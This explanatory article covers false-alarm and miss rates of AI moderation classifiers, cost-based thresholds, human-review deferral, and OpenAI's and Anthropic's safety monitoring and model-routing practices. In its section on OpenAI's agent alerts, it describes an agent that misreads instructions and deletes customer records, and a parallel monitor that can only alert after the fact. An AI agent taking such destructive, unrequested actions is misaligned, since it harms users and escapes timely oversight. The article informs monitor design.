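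Alerts about harmful content need two other measures. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured both rates on seven public benchmarks, which include violent and illegal requests, insults in conversations, hateful statements about groups, and harmless questions that look dangerous. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each benchmark, about half of them harmful, and asked six open general-purpose models whether to flag each item. The confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer.

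The last three columns show a model's error rate on the items it decides alone when people review none of the items, the fifth with the lowest confidence, or the half with the lowest confidence.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Error rate, no review | Fifth reviewed | Half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
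| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model that Hu tested for comparison, flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and still missed 19.4% of the harmful ones.

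Reviewing the least confident items helped every model, but by very different amounts. The half of the items where Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was lowest contained 84% of its errors. For OLMo the figure was 62%, not far above the 50% that random selection would catch. OLMo's confidence was much too high on harmful items, so many of its misses probably stayed in the unreviewed half.

The rates depend heavily on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" and repeated part of the test. On the benchmark of moral judgments, the share of harmful items OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama flagged too much under every prompt, but its false-alarm rate on the harmless questions that look dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. A company therefore has to measure these rates with the prompt it will use.

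### Why most flags can be wrong

Most services see a far smaller share of harmful content than a balanced benchmark contains. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. At the rates in the table, Qwen2.5-32B would flag about 91 of them. It would also flag 18.6% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 1,841. Under 5% of its flags would be correct, compared with 83% on a balanced set.

The flags would still be useful. Only about 9 of the 8,067 unflagged messages would be harmful, so the harmful share would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. But the company would have to review, delay or block 1,841 harmless messages.

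Hu also tested four guards, which are models built specifically for moderation. The table applies their rates to the same 10,000 messages.

| System | False alarms | Misses | Correct flags | False flags | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 91 | 1,841 | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 66 | 475 | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 50 | 376 | 11.7% |
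| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 89 | 1,297 | 6.4% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 83 | 1,851 | 4.3% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raise far fewer false alarms than Qwen2.5-32B but miss many more harmful items. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses. The comparison is approximate because Hu left the moral judgments out of the guards' test, and because WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with two of the benchmarks.

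When harmful messages are this rare, a classifier that finds 91% of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right. Slightly reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than finding the last few harmful messages.

Rates from a balanced benchmark may not apply to real traffic. Benchmark designers often choose harmless items that are hard to tell from harmful ones, while most real messages are about deliveries and passwords, so real false-alarm rates could be much lower. Qwen2.5-32B's false-alarm rate ranged from 6% on the conversation benchmark to 30% on a broad collection of questions and answers. At the conversation benchmark's rates, about 14% of the model's flags would be right.

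The benefit of human review may not carry over from the balanced benchmark to the example with 1% harmful messages either. Qwen2.5-32B's errors on the benchmark include many harmful messages it missed, but in the example, more than 99% of its errors are false alarms. Reviewing the least confident half of its classifications might then mostly correct false alarms.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

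Hu compares models by their average cost per item:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of harmful items, FA is the false-alarm rate, and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B has a weighted error of 0.99 × 0.186 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.087, or about 0.19 per item. OLMo's is about 0.15, because its low false-alarm rate matters more than its many misses when harm is rare. Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six models at 1%, and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest in most other situations.

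That comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 100%. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 10, or 0.10 per item, which is lower than either model's. On the published rates, either Qwen2.5-32B or flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo for any values of π and λ.

Flagging is worthwhile only if λ exceeds the number of false flags per correct flag. In the 10,000 messages, that number is about 20 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7 for Llama Guard 3. A company screening for mild rudeness would probably do better without Qwen2.5-32B's flags, but one screening for credible threats of violence would want them.

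As with alerts about likely errors, the costs also determine the best threshold. If an item has a probability q of being harmful, passing it costs λq on average and flagging it costs 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when

q > 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a harmful item is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anything with more than a 9.1% chance of being harmful. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the great majority of flagged items may be harmless.

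The probability q must be the one in real traffic, not on the benchmark. An item with a 90% chance of being harmful in a balanced set has odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real items are harmful, and they otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, the odds fall to 9 to 99 and the probability to 8.3%. That is below the 9.1% threshold, so the company should let the item through. Hu reduced the models' calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling, but fitted the temperatures on balanced data, so a company would still have to adjust the probabilities for the rarity of harmful items.

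### Learning when to ask a person

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to decide when a moderation decision should go to a person. The language model first answers whether an item breaks a rule. Its four possible answers are "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the rule is unclear". The second model then estimates the chance that this answer is right from three kinds of input:

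- how the language model spread its probability over possible answers, including the highest probability, the margin and the entropy
- the confidence that the language model stated in words and as a number
- whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers

The second model is a weighted sum of these inputs, with the weights kept small to avoid fitting noise in the training data. Items with a low estimate go to a person, and the inconclusive answers help decide what happens next. An item with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear rule is a reason to rewrite the guidelines.

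One test used English texts that people had labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, made 150 errors in 900 decisions. The table compares three ways of handling those decisions. The counts and accuracies are calculated from the F1 scores that Bachar and colleagues published.

| | Trust every decision | Review small margins | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
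| Sent to a person | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors among those | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors left | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Retained accuracy | 83.3% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |

The learned model reached almost the same retained accuracy with fewer than half as many reviews. Its alert precision was 71%, compared with 35% for the margin. This is good evidence that combining signals can help, at least when the simplest score is weak. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, whose token probabilities already ranked errors well, the learned model improved AUROC by less than one percentage point.

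The published costs exaggerate the savings. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. Their formula is

cost = E × missed errors + (A − E) × caught errors + A × unneeded reviews

where E is the cost of an error and A the cost of a review. A caught error already saves money because it no longer counts as missed. Subtracting E for it again credits the same saving twice. Without the second credit, and measured in units of one error, trusting every decision costs 150, reviewing small margins costs 245, and the learned model costs 140. The learned model is still the cheapest, but it saves about 7% compared with no review at all, not 70%.

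Such a small saving is unsurprising, because at this review cost, a review lowers the expected total cost only when the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If reviews cost a tenth as much as errors, the total costs at the same thresholds would be 60 for the learned model and 66 for the margin, both far below 150. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right and that a missed threat costs as much as a wrongly flagged joke.

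The results were less consistent on short videos in 12 languages. With GPT-4o mini, the learned model cut the number of reviews from 107 to 80 and ranked errors better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it ranked errors worse than the simple scores (AUROC 0.68 vs. 0.75), yet its published cost was lower, mostly because it requested 20 reviews instead of 90. With two open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B, its cost was the same as that of reviewing outputs with small margins. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences between methods mean little.

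### OpenAI's alerts about what an agent does

When a language model can act, harm may come from its actions rather than its text. OpenAI monitors its Astra models for actions that the user may not have intended. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions in a situation with serious consequences. An agent asked to tidy a folder might start deleting customer records.

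OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four categories of alert: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and other. Each alert identifies the request and the model so that developers can find the work in their own records. The "request_paused" field shows whether the system registered a block, but "true" does not confirm that the agent stopped.

The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent may already have deleted the records by the time the alert appears, and the block does not restore them. Withholding a doubtful answer keeps the error from reaching anyone, but a late alert about an action can only limit further damage. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

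An alert is a request for review and does not prove wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that, where the app allows it, users can read the findings, compare them with what they wanted, and let the agent continue. In the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, a stopped conversation cannot resume. A false alarm there can end a long task, so it is more disruptive than one that a user can dismiss.

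OpenAI has separate checks for users who may be breaking its rules. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a first step in which the system may delay an answer while it runs more checks. If the system has high confidence in a violation, it can block the user's access entirely. A false alarm at the first step may delay an innocent user by a few seconds, so OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms there than when it blocks access.

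### Anthropic's routing to a weaker model

An alert about a likely error often sends the case to a stronger model, whereas an alert about harmful content can send it to a weaker one. Anthropic does the latter with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Smaller AI systems screen each request, and a less capable model answers those flagged as related to areas such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic originally used Claude Opus 4.8 for this and told users whenever it happened. The weaker model can still help a student with homework but offers less help to someone planning an attack.

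A false alarm also matters less when the user gets a substitute answer rather than a refusal, which justifies a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. An updated cybersecurity classifier then flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

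Anthropic initially blocked almost everything in biology because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for everyone else. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If all the requests that were no longer flagged were harmless, at most about 15% of the earlier flags were correct. The announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so we can't tell from it whether the new classifier lets more harmful requests through.

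The newest version, Claude Fable 5.2, still works this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. If users turn off switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* points out that the classifiers also read files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a fallback.

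Users can only correct for a false alarm if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced language models. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

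### Published false-alarm rates

Companies are more likely to publish how often an alert goes off than how often it is wrong. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Since few sessions involve misuse, at most roughly 5% of harmless sessions triggered a false alarm, but the figure doesn't show how many of the triggers were mistakes. The rate also varied widely between users, so a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly even though a novelist might never have seen one.

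Refusal rates also put an upper limit on false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports that an Anthropic classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38% and added 23% to the computation required. Even if every refusal by the newer system was a mistake, its false-alarm rate would be hundreds of times lower than Qwen2.5-32B's on Safety-Flag. The two systems look for different things, but the size of the difference is a strong reason not to apply benchmark rates to real traffic.

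*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after it answers, whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, so these figures leave out any misuse that both systems missed.

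Even a 1% false-positive rate produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. If the stronger classifier would flag 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would find 78 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score and a one-sentence explanation, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases instead of reading all 1,077 flagged conversations in order.
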